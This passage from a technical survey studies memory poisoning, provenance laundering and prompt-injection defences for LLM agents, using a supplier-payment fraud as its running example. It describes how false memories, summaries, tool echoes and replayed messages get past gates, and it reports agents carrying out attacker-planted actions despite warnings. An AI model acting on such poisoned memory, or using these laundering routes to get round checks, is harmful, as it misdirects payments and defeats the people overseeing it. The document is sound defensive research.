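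*MemSecBench* measures how well agents clean their memory without such links. Its researchers ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Once a harmful memory was in place, they asked the agent to repair its memory without saying which entry was bad. On average, agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but kept all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, so in about 30% they dealt with the harmful content but lost legitimate memories.

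Results depended heavily on the software around the model. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, complete repair succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw and 24.0% on Hermes. Each case ran only once per combination, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

These figures show how difficult selective repair is when an agent has to judge what to remove. They do not show that parent records would do better, because the benchmark did not test repair by ancestry. Ouyang and Hou's graph has the necessary links, but the repairs they tested changed the details of an action and did not change the memory store. The results of repair by ancestry would also depend on how accurate the links are. If every retrieved memory counts as a parent, the repair removes too much, and if a link is missing, a copy of the false number remains.

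### A correct tag on a false statement

Suppose a fraudster phones Alice, claims to work for the supplier, and persuades her to type in the new account number. The system records Alice as the source, her message as the channel and 0 as the trust level. Every field is correct, but the account number is false, and any summary based only on trusted notes like this one will also be trusted. The number from the web page would have had the lowest trust level even if it had been accurate.

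Biba's report uses a similarly limited idea of integrity, in which a system only has to keep to a defined standard of behaviour, whether or not the standard is good. Louck's defence covers actions such as payments, but allows untrusted memories to appear in ordinary answers as long as the agent shows where they came from. If Bob only asks which account the supplier uses, the assistant may give him the false number with a note that it came from a web page, and Bob has to decide whether to believe it.

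## The case for fixed rules at the point of action

Advocates of fixed rules assume that some bad memories will always get in. The provenance tag on the false account number protects Bob only if something reads it before the money is sent, and they want ordinary code to do that rather than the model.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares this with how companies came to treat malware. They stopped expecting to keep all of it out and worked on limiting the damage from any that ran. He cites a study in which human attackers got past all 12 prompt-injection defences they faced. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of two detectors from Meta on 8,400 emails, with neutral and authority-asserting versions that differed in one clause. Given one email of each kind, the detectors ranked the authority-asserting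 one as more suspicious 43% and 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the gate reads and decides

When the model proposes an action, the policy gate receives the principal, the tool, the arguments and the provenance tags on those arguments, and then allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. For supplier payments, a company might write three rules, using MemLineage's trust levels, and have the gate apply the first one that matches:

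```
gate(principal, tool, arguments, tags):
  1. if tool is pay_supplier and principal may not pay suppliers: REFUSE
  2. if tool is pay_supplier and tags.account.level is 2 or 3:    ASK
  3. if tool is pay_supplier and tags.account.level is 0 or 1:    ALLOW
  if no rule matches: REFUSE
```

| Who asks for the payment | Where the account number came from | Level | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
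| Bob | The web page | 3 | 2 | Ask |
| Bob | The summary that merged the page with Alice's note | 3 | 2 | Ask |
| Bob | The company's authenticated invoice system | 0 | 3 | Allow |
| A trainee with no right to pay | The company's authenticated invoice system | 0 | 1 | Refuse |

In the first two cases, Bob should see the exact number and that it came from a web page, so he knows to check it with the supplier.

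The rules work only if every action passes through the gate, which is also the first requirement for a reference monitor in Biba's report. An agent that can run shell commands and read the bank's access key could call the bank directly and skip the payment tool. McKerchar recommends that a separate process hold the key and make the call in a fixed format, so the agent can choose only the tool and its parameters. The company can then check each call against rules written in a policy language such as Cedar. He suggests starting in a mode that only logs what the rules would have blocked.

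### Why a warning in the prompt is not enough

A cheaper option is to show the model each memory's tag and tell it not to act on untrusted ones. Microsoft has published five principles for agent memory, and the second warns that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." In summary, the principles are:

1. Save a memory only if it reflects what the user legitimately intended, and record where it came from.
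2. Control access to memory and isolation with deterministic systems outside the model.
3. Check retrieved memories again for relevance, age and tampering.
4. Give security teams a record of what changed, when, why and from where.
5. Let users review, edit and delete what the system remembers.

The second principle is meant to keep memories from leaking between users, agents and organisations. Its reasoning also applies to payments, because a model that may ignore an instruction about whose memory to read may also ignore one about which memory to act on. Microsoft presents the principles as the direction it is heading in. The protections it lists for Microsoft 365 Copilot include injection classifiers, a check that each explicit memory write fits the user's intent, and audit logs, but no gate that checks a memory's origin before a later action.

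Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, tested whether a security warning would stop one unnamed frontier model from acting on an attacker's tip saved in its memory. In their scenario, an attacker emails a tip about a daily "health check" that includes the attacker's web address, and the agent saves a note of it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check from the email. The model received the note inside markers for untrusted content, along with the security warning that OpenClaw uses, but in 19 of 20 runs it still scheduled a job that would report to the attacker's address. It did so in 7 of 10 runs of a two-stage version of the test. The warning made little difference in this small test of one scenario, perhaps because the owner really had asked for the job.

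### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds a gate into the way the agent plans. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". A capability in CaMeL is a record attached to a value, showing where the value came from and who may read it. Based on the account in *CaMeLoT* by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), the system would handle Bob's request as follows:

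1. A privileged model reads Bob's request but none of the stored memories. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that searches memory for the supplier's account, extracts the number and pays it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It keeps the search result in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the result and returns the account number in a fixed format.
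4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to the number, based on everything that went into it.
5. When the program reaches the payment, a Python function checks the capabilities of the arguments and either allows the call or denies it with a reason.

The first three steps protect the agent's control flow, meaning which tools it calls and in what order. Hidden text in the memory can't add a second payment, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing that text. The text can still change the account number, which is all the attacker needs in Bob's case, and only the last two steps address this.

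### How FIDES labels what the model has seen

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach in which the model chooses each step as it goes. Every piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. The conversation's own labels combine those of everything the model has read.

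Suppose the memory search returns a note containing the untrusted account number. Showing the number to the model would make the conversation untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or inspect it. Inspecting it makes the whole conversation untrusted, which restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

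Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy. For a consequential action such as a payment, the basic policy requires both the decision to call the tool and all its arguments to be trusted. For a tool that sends information out, another policy requires

recipients ⊆ readers(information)

This would stop the assistant from emailing the supplier a note that only Alice and Bob may read.

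FIDES can also account for how much information an answer can carry. For example, whether an email asks for a meeting is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit. A company might therefore let an untrusted answer to such a question trigger a calendar entry. An attacker could still make the answer wrong but could not fit new instructions into it.

Bob's protection depends on whether the policy covers arguments. Costa and colleagues write that the policies in their benchmark tests "do not check tool arguments". Under such a policy, his payment could go through with the false number hidden in a variable, because Bob himself made the decision to pay. Costa and colleagues add that a company can also require trusted arguments, as the second payment rule above effectively does.

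### Results on older models

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, pairing them with hostile instructions. After discounting cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent. With FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off and none when they were on. A basic agent with labels and policy checks also stopped every attack, so hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent complete more legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

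| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the basic agent on the travel tasks for two reasons. The policies allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted conversation, so the basic agent lost nothing, and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

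Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, though neither CaMeL nor the researchers' extension of it blocked the plan. Both systems blocked the plan in 17 more. A better model could reduce the planning failures, but many of the refusals follow from the rules.

### Systems that build on CaMeL and FIDES

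In FIDES, the model isn't given the rules, so it may inspect a variable unnecessarily and then be blocked from making a payment. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a successor called Prudentia that gives the model each tool's policy and the conversation's label. The model can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten invoices, Bob can endorse the email once instead of answering ten separate questions.

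With the o4-mini model on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed 19.2 human interventions across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1%, FIDES 50.1%, and an agent that needs approval for every consequential action 24.3%. Vouching for an email is convenient but risky, because the user vouches for everything in it, including any line they may have missed. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

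CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each running CaMeL: one to query a database, one to send messages, and one to coordinate the other two. The researchers planted a hostile instruction in the database. The coordinating agent copied the query result into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the instruction and added an email to the attacker.

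The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the data's labels attached. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The flaw therefore made little difference to the average success rate, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. The experiments used no policies on tool arguments, so they tested only the protection of control flow.

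Other extensions check the agent's program before any of it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can enforce rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's checks on single calls cannot easily express. A rule that the agent must not pay until somebody has confirmed the account would have the form

A[¬pay U confirmed]

which means that on every possible path through the program, no payment happens until confirmation does. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this, since they chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. Checking in advance has limits of its own, because some facts, such as who can currently read a file, are known only when the program runs. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo.

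Odersky, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have the agent write its actions in the programming language Scala 3, whose compiler can track capabilities. Here a capability is a variable that gives the program access to a resource or an effect, such as sending a message. The compiler can reject a program if a section of code that handles secret data has outside effects. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance.

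### A gate for memories that act later

Maloyan and Namiot designed their gate for agents that run continuously and keep memories, skills and scheduled jobs. It stores provenance with everything that can enter the model's context. Five checkpoints in the software record where content came from when it arrives, when the agent saves or retrieves a memory, and when it changes or loads a skill. Another five decide whether an action may go ahead. For an action a, the rule is, in simplified notation:

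allow(a) if and only if known(a) ∧ traced(a) ∧ (sources(a) ⊆ T ∨ approved(a))

The action must be of a listed type, and the system must know the origin of everything that contributed to it. Either all those sources must belong to T, the set of sources the owner trusts, or the owner must have approved the action. Bob's request and the web page both contributed to his payment. The page is not in T, so the payment needs the owner's approval.

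An approval covers one exact action. The system computes a hash of the action's type, inputs, arguments, target and device, and the approval contains that hash, an expiry time and a code that works only once. If Bob approves a payment of 4,000 euros to one account, the agent can't use his approval for a different account or for a second payment. Approvals arrive through a separate hardware-backed channel that the model can't write to. By contrast, OpenClaw's existing approval step for shell commands depends on the command, not on the origin of the data behind it.

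Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate lets an action through only if all its sources are trusted or a trusted owner has approved that exact action. The proof depends on seven assumptions about the software:

- Every read and write passes through a checkpoint.
- Source tags come from authenticated channels, and the model can't edit them.
- The system can list everything that influenced an action, or else it refuses the action.
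- Approvals arrive only through the separate channel.
- Nobody can forge an approval.
- Each approval works only once.
- Two different actions can't feasibly have the same hash.

The first assumption is hard to meet because a skill may include code that reaches the operating system directly, and the researchers say that such code must be confined to a sandbox. They have built the decision code and connected five of the ten checkpoints to a partial imitation of OpenClaw's scheduler. There, the gate blocked the health-check attack and allowed a job that came only from the owner. They have not yet measured how well the gate resists determined attackers or how much legitimate work it blocks.

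The gate probably blocks many actions, because it checks the whole context rather than individual records. If Bob's assistant reads one web page in the morning, every consequential action later in that session needs his approval.

### When the rules block legitimate work

In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Under FIDES's rules, reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the agent can't schedule the transaction the user wanted. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended. But companies do pay bills that outsiders send as files, and genuine and forged invoices get the same "outside file" label.

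*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off with newly generated attack cases. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but its utility was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, the injection detector, let through 7.5% of attacks and kept utility at 90%. Many companies would choose PromptArmor on those figures, but it is a riskier choice for memory because it caught fewer than half of the weak-signal attacks that Dash and colleagues tried.

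Asking the user instead of refusing lets the work continue, but Kolluri and colleagues and McKerchar both warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. McKerchar advises approving safe and frequent actions automatically and saving human approval for rare and irreversible ones. With the payment rules, the company could keep verified records of its regular suppliers' accounts. The third rule would then allow most payments, and Bob would have to answer a question only when an account is new.

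### What the gate cannot see

If Bob asks which account the supplier uses and then makes the payment himself on the bank's website, the assistant calls no payment tool, so the gate can't stop the payment. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential in their main design, although they say the system could check answers too. They also didn't count attacks that only changed the text of a message or answer, so their count of zero doesn't mean the agents' answers were reliable.

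The gate also depends on accurate tags. The false number that the fraudster gave Alice by phone has level 0, so the third rule allows the payment. *APEX* (2026) points out that when a system tracks labels through a model's work, each label has to survive the model's summarising and rephrasing.

Labels must also persist between sessions. FIDES's formal model includes labels for data that tools write, but its benchmark assigned labels when tools read data during a single task. Suppose the assistant saves the false account number in an ordinary memory store that has no field for a label. In the next session, the search returns the number without its label, even if the first session tracked it correctly. The memory tool must therefore save the label with the number and return both. If the label is missing, Maloyan and Namiot's gate refuses the payment, whereas a gate that treats unlabelled memories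 as trusted by default would allow the payment to the attacker.

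## Can a memory lose its provenance tag or gain false trust?

A policy gate that reads provenance tags is only as reliable as the tags. Before Bob asks for his payment, the false account number may pass through several summaries, a tool and a change of session, and its untrusted label has to survive all of them. Researchers disagree about what the label should depend on. MemLineage derives a memory's trust from the records it came from. Louck argues that an attacker can break the links to those records, so the system should set a memory's authority once, when it arrives, based on the channel that delivered it.

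### Three forms of laundering

Louck describes three ways in which the number from the web page could come to look trustworthy:

- **The agent's own summary.** The assistant rewrites the page as a short note, "The supplier's account is 12345678". The note is genuinely the agent's own writing, and if the link to the page is lost, it looks harmless.
- **An echo from a trusted tool.** The assistant passes the page to a company tool that tidies up supplier details, and the tool returns the same number. The tool is authentic, but the number still comes from the attacker.
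- **False agreement.** The attacker puts the number on three web pages, and a defence that counts supporting memories takes the repetition as confirmation.

Louck calls a defence D malleable if there is a memory x and a series of laundering steps τ such that

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

where D(x) is the authority the defence gives to x. In words, an attacker can raise the memory's authority without the consent of anyone trusted.

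Ordinary software faults can have similar effects. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a consolidation step that rebuilt the metadata of merged records from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of earlier records that supported each lesson. A separate fault counted a record twice if the model repeated the record's number during a merge. The software now compares total support before and after each merge.

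Summaries also very often remove the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, small open models rewrote outside content to look like user history in 96 to 100% of cases, even where few attacks succeeded.

### Three theorems about a small model

Louck described agent memory in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can change step by step, and had a program explore every state the model could reach. The safety rule is that an untrusted memory must not cause a consequential action unless enough independent trusted principals endorse it or the user has just approved that exact action. Louck states three results:

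1. An attacker can get past any gate that decides from a memory's content, or from derivation links that laundering can alter. The attack needs only three steps, which are to write the memory, paraphrase it and act on it.
2. If the system does not record a memory's origin when writing it, the model can reach an unsafe state.
3. If authority depends on the recorded origin, and only independent endorsement or a fresh approval can raise it, the model never reaches an unsafe state.

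The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two endorsers. The third result covers all 3,270 of its reachable states. To extend that result to larger systems, Louck found a condition that implies safety and that each step preserves. The program verified both properties for the small model, but Louck worked out by hand the argument that the number of memories and sessions makes no difference.

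Under the second result, origin labels are necessary only when the company wants some payments to go through without asking Bob. A gate that asked him to approve every payment would satisfy the safety rule without labels.

All three results also assume that the system identifies every channel correctly. *Utility Under Attack* similarly assumes that attackers cannot raise the trust level of what they write, and acknowledges that, by Louck's argument, this assumption "is not free".

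### How authority stays tied to origin

Louck's system, TMA-NM, would handle the false account number as follows:

1. When the assistant saves the number, ordinary code sets what the memory may do. Messages from the user and outputs of trusted tools can justify actions, the agent's own notes can inform answers, and a web page can justify nothing.
2. Anything derived from the page, including what a trusted tool makes of it, inherits its distrust through taint propagation.
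3. When the assistant calls the payment tool, the gate checks whether an untrusted memory supplied the account number. If none did, the payment goes ahead.
4. If one did, the gate looks for at least two independent trusted principals that endorse the same number, such as the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank.
5. Without two endorsements, the gate needs a fresh approval from Bob for that exact payment, much like the single-use approvals in Maloyan and Namiot's gate.

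Publishing the same number on more web pages doesn't help the attacker, because untrusted sources cannot endorse anything. Two trusted sources count as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream data. Shared upstream data may be hard to rule out. For example, the supplier register and the invoice system could both have copied the number from the same fraudulent email.

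### Results on eight models

Louck compared five rules on eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1, from six companies. Every rule allowed all the legitimate actions that two trusted principals had endorsed. The table gives attack success rates and shows whether legitimate actions based on untrusted information went ahead automatically without that endorsement.

| Defence | Laundering succeeded | Direct attack succeeded | Unendorsed actions automatic? |
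|---|---|---|---|
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | No |
| Lineage | 47% | 0% | No |
| Trust score | 68% | 0% | Yes |
| Single-session capabilities | 68% | 84% | Yes |
| No defence | 68% | 84% | Yes |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts at each form of laundering, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2%. A further study removed one mechanism at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Removing endorsement let no attacks through, but utility fell from 96% to 77% because the agent could no longer act on legitimate outside information.

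Louck tested whether better tuning would make a content detector effective. Three models scored memories from 0 to 100 for signs of malice, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked them. A lenient threshold of 75 allowed every legitimate action but also 25.9% of laundering attacks. A threshold of 5 allowed 3.7% of attacks but only a third of legitimate actions. The detector stopped every attack only when it also blocked every legitimate action.

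The labels also survived in Mem0, which rewrites text when it stores it, because Louck kept them in a separate record that Mem0 could not change. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without it. TMA-NM also stopped all 1,152 attempts using four attack methods published by other researchers, which succeeded 38.2% of the time against an undefended agent.

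### Why the zero needs care

Louck wrote the competing defences as fixed rules, and those rules largely determine the results. The capability rule treats stored memory as clean and therefore authorises whatever the agent retrieves, so its results match those of the undefended agent. The lineage rule treats a memory as trusted when its link to the source is missing, and the summary test removes that link.

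The lineage score of 47% shows how mechanical the comparison is. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 74% of the time through summaries, 68% through tool echoes and 61% through false agreement. If a rule lets through everything in the first two groups and nothing in the third, the average is

(74 + 68 + 0) / 3 = 47%

The benchmark therefore shows which attacks each rule misses and how often the models attempt them, but not how the full MemLineage, CaMeL or FIDES systems would perform.

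TMA-NM's zero is also partly built in. The formal model allows an action only if it satisfies the safety rule, so no unsafe action can go through if the labels are right. Louck says the zero follows from the design. A deterministic gate ought to behave this way, but the result is little evidence of whether a company could keep its labels right.

Working out which memory supplied a value is difficult. The study of different trigger styles did this by matching text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade the match by disguising the value. The agent might also assemble an account number from several untrusted fragments. To solve this, Louck proposes attaching a capability to each value, as CaMeL does.

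The 100% figure for endorsed actions also needs care, because it covers only actions that two trusted principals supported. TMA-NM sent every other legitimate action based on untrusted information to the user for confirmation. Louck has not measured how often routine work has two independent sources. If most new suppliers have only one source, Bob will have to answer many confirmation requests.

The guarantee covers only actions by a single agent, so it excludes memory shared between agents. It also doesn't stop untrusted memories from influencing the agent's answers, which happened often under every defence, including TMA-NM.

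A compromised trusted channel is the most serious gap. Louck tested attacks in which compromised principals endorse a false value. With an endorsement threshold of two, the attacks never succeeded with one compromised principal but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Raising the threshold to three brought the success rate back to zero.

However, the gate requires endorsements only when the value comes from an untrusted memory. If an attacker takes over the company's invoice system and it returns the false number directly, the number is labelled trusted, and the rule as written would allow the payment without a second source. The result for one compromised principal doesn't cover this case.

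### How advocates of links and capabilities can reply

MemLineage stopped laundering by summary in the tests that gave every retrieved memory full weight, because paraphrasing a memory could not break the link to its source. Ouyang and Hou's guarantee that distrust persists holds only while every link in the chain stays above the threshold. Louck's criticism therefore applies to the two weak points described earlier, estimated weights and default trust in memories without parents.

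Louck tested a stricter lineage rule that refuses an action when its source is unclear. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through tool echoes still succeeded, and the rule blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. Lineage advocates can object that the echo result depends on treating the tool's output as fully trusted. Ouyang and Hou classify tool results as only semi-trusted, because an attacker may control what the tool reads.

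Louck accepts that lineage would also stop echoes if laundering could not weaken its labels, but counts such a system as a version of TMA-NM. The two sides therefore disagree less than one might expect from the theorems. TMA-NM also has to identify the web page as a note's source before the note can inherit the page's untrusted status. In practice, both sides have to decide what the system should assume when it cannot identify a note's source.

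Advocates of capabilities can reply that their designs don't have to assume that memory is clean, since FIDES's formal model also covers stored data. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL after the software had condensed a conversation containing an attack. The attacker's action succeeded in 3 of 36 banking cases, compared with none when the researchers removed the attack from the summary. The test differs from Louck's, but it suggests that 68% is a poor estimate for this kind of design.

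### How often consolidation erases the source

Independent evidence supports Louck's concern about summaries. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversation histories from customer service tasks. The user states a fact in one version of each pair, while in the other the same fact comes only from a source that cannot authorise its later use, such as an outside report. If both versions produce the memory "The user lives in Seattle", the agent can no longer tell whether it may update the user's profile.

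One study tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing products, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gained authority that their source lacked. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of the facts in question.

On average, the models dropped the unauthorised fact in 74.0% of cases, kept it with its limits intact in 8.2%, and gave it too much authority in 17.8%. This means about two thirds of the facts they kept gained false authority. When Zhan and colleagues told the models which fact to keep, the models gave it too much authority in 55.8% of all cases. An added instruction to preserve who said it and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%.

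The researchers then gave seven models memories with no record of their source. The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the matching permitted action in 49.4%, so the original source made almost no difference. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced forbidden actions to 40.5%, while a separate, correct authority label reduced them to 5.8%. But GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases with the correct label, which is a good reason for a gate to check the label too.

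In a test of the whole process, a language model identified the message behind each memory, and code assigned a label based on that message's role in the conversation. Saving these labels reduced forbidden actions from 59 of 350 to none, while permitted actions went from 139 to 140. This is encouraging for companies that lack perfect records of what each memory was derived from. But an attacker could try to mislead the model, so the labels are not tied to origin as strictly as Louck requires.

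One baseline in the experiments assumed the worst, giving every memory the least permissive label of any eligible source in the conversation. Forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but so did permitted ones. TMA-NM risks a similar loss of permitted actions if it treats everything in the agent's context as a possible source. Louck's benchmark avoids most of this loss because each of its endorsed actions had two trusted supporters.

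### When the label ends with the session

A memory can also lack a provenance label because the system never saves it. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies three agents that share a document store and write company reports. An attacker uploads one document that looks like a compliance policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid. A classifier trained to detect memory poisoning raised no alert in 508 checks. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agent cited the planted document as authority in its reasoning.

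The researchers ran FIDES with labels that lasted only for the session. By the next session, the document had lost its label in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. They then saved an "external" label with each uploaded document and removed instructions about data fields when retrieving documents with that label. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. FIDES still blocked nearly all the attacks within a single session, so the comparison measures the gap between sessions described earlier, not a general failure of FIDES.

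The replacement also has weaknesses. It removes instructions by matching patterns in the text, so an attacker can evade it by rewording them. Ahad and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent's summary can carry the external document's content into a new record with an internal label. This is Louck's first form of laundering, so saving a label when a record is written is not enough unless later summaries inherit it.

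Without a record of the source, investigators may also fix the wrong thing. Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods of analysing agent logs to 64 failures that the planted documents had caused. One method attributed every failure to the model, another attributed 32 to it, and the third was inconclusive. If a company then retrains its model, the documents remain in place and the failures return.

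Their alternative is to remove suspect records one at a time and rerun the task until the failure disappears. This method identified the cause in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

### When a summary counts as the user's words

A summary can also give outside text the highest level of trust. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. This is dangerous for a defence such as Progent, which uses the latest user message to determine which actions the agent may take.

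In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what was in a notice. The notice contained the attacker's account number as plain data, with no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies that Progent derived from the compaction summary allowed payment to the attacker in 290 of 320 cases (91%), while policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

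Progent normally derives one policy per session, so a later summary cannot change it. Fei and colleagues had it derive a new policy for each request because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks with a fixed policy, compared with 68% without one. The weakness therefore comes from their extension, which makes Progent more useful in long sessions.

Better summarising models solved only part of the problem. Two frontier models marked hostile instructions as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but mostly left plain account numbers unmarked. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that helps to explain this:

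p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV

The left side is the rate at which a defence that reads only text accepts genuine records, minus the rate at which it accepts forged ones. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the two kinds of text can be told apart, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, a defence that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. The inequality supports Louck's first theorem by a different route and doesn't depend on a small model of memory.

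The remedy gives the agent the summary but gives Progent only the user's original messages, which the system authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent worked from the summary.

Authenticating each message separately did not stop an attacker who could write to the saved session from replaying an old message with a valid mark. A design that checked only the marks accepted the replayed message in every trial. The attacker could also leave out a later message in which the user cancelled a request. The final version therefore also checks that the list of messages is complete and in order, and allows no actions if it isn't.

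### Permissions that change

A memory whose origin is recorded correctly can also lead an agent to allow an action that is no longer permitted. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. A manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record with no authority lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent updates its memory to match, and the buyer's order for refreshments goes through.

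Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers on cases from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Agents carried out an average of 27.7% of unauthorised requests when a model updated structured memory one step at a time, compared with 0.8% when it wrote the memory once from the full history. Once a false permission was in memory, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials.

An origin check can catch the purchasing record, because the record has no authority to change a permission. But if the agent failed to save the manager's amendment, its memory still allows coffee, and an origin check cannot detect the error. The manager did grant that permission, so the memory's origin is correct and only its scope is out of date. SAFE-Mem (Li, Kang and colleagues) proposes that each claim should carry a scope as well as an authority, but a scope label also has to change when the permission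 does.

Rebuilding memory from the full history every three updates reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3% on average, but the timing mattered. In a small procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading records and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

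## Can these defences stop a plain false statement?

Suppose a web page gives the supplier's notice period as 30 days, but Bob's company has to give 90. The assistant saves the 30-day figure while working for Bob. Months later, he asks when he must give notice, gets the wrong date and is tied to the supplier for another year. The page contained no instruction, and the assistant made no tool call that a policy gate could have held. Louck's guarantee for origin-bound memory doesn't help either, because it excludes memories that only influence answers.

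### What three false memories per question can do

In *Utility Under Attack*, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi measured the damage from plain false statements. He used LongMemEval, a benchmark that places the answer to each question within a long chat history, and Aegis, an open-source memory system from his own company. Each of the 120 questions had a separate namespace with about 250 short exchanges.

For each question, a language model received the true answer and wrote three ordinary-looking exchanges that asserted a false one. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false exchanges gave the number as 15. These 360 memories made up about 1.2% of the store. Aegis labelled them untrusted and the genuine conversation "internal", a higher trust level.

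Aegis then retrieved 15 memories per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those alone. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false memory ranked first for every question, and on average three of the 15 memories were false.

The 1.2% figure understates the attack, because every question had three false memories written specifically for it. An attacker who couldn't predict what users would ask would probably do less damage. But the false memories were written in a single attempt, without tuning against the search system, so a more determined attacker might do better.

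### Why the screen missed all 360

Aegis screens memories before it stores them, but it rejected none of the false ones. The screen works better against prompt injections. In a standard test, its strongest version caught 83.2% of them and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences chosen because they contain suspicious words. Of the 208 injections it caught, 155 set off a filter for passwords and other secrets because they contained text that looked like login details, which a sentence about playlists does not.

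Karunanidhi argues that better detection would not close this gap. To recognise the false number, the screen would need the user's real playlist count, and then the agent would not need the memory. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a write-time check that asks a model several times whether it supports a proposed fact, and stores the fact only if average support is high enough. This could catch a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but a model has no independent information about Bob's contract.

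The same problem arises with recent news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, planted invented articles in news archives that forecasting systems search, then had the forecasting model filter out retrieved passages it judged to be fabricated. The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles, but also 47% of the genuine articles about new events. When the researchers instead changed one fact in a genuine article, the filter removed only 35% of the altered versions. The false notice period is closer to this second case, since everything else on the page may be true.

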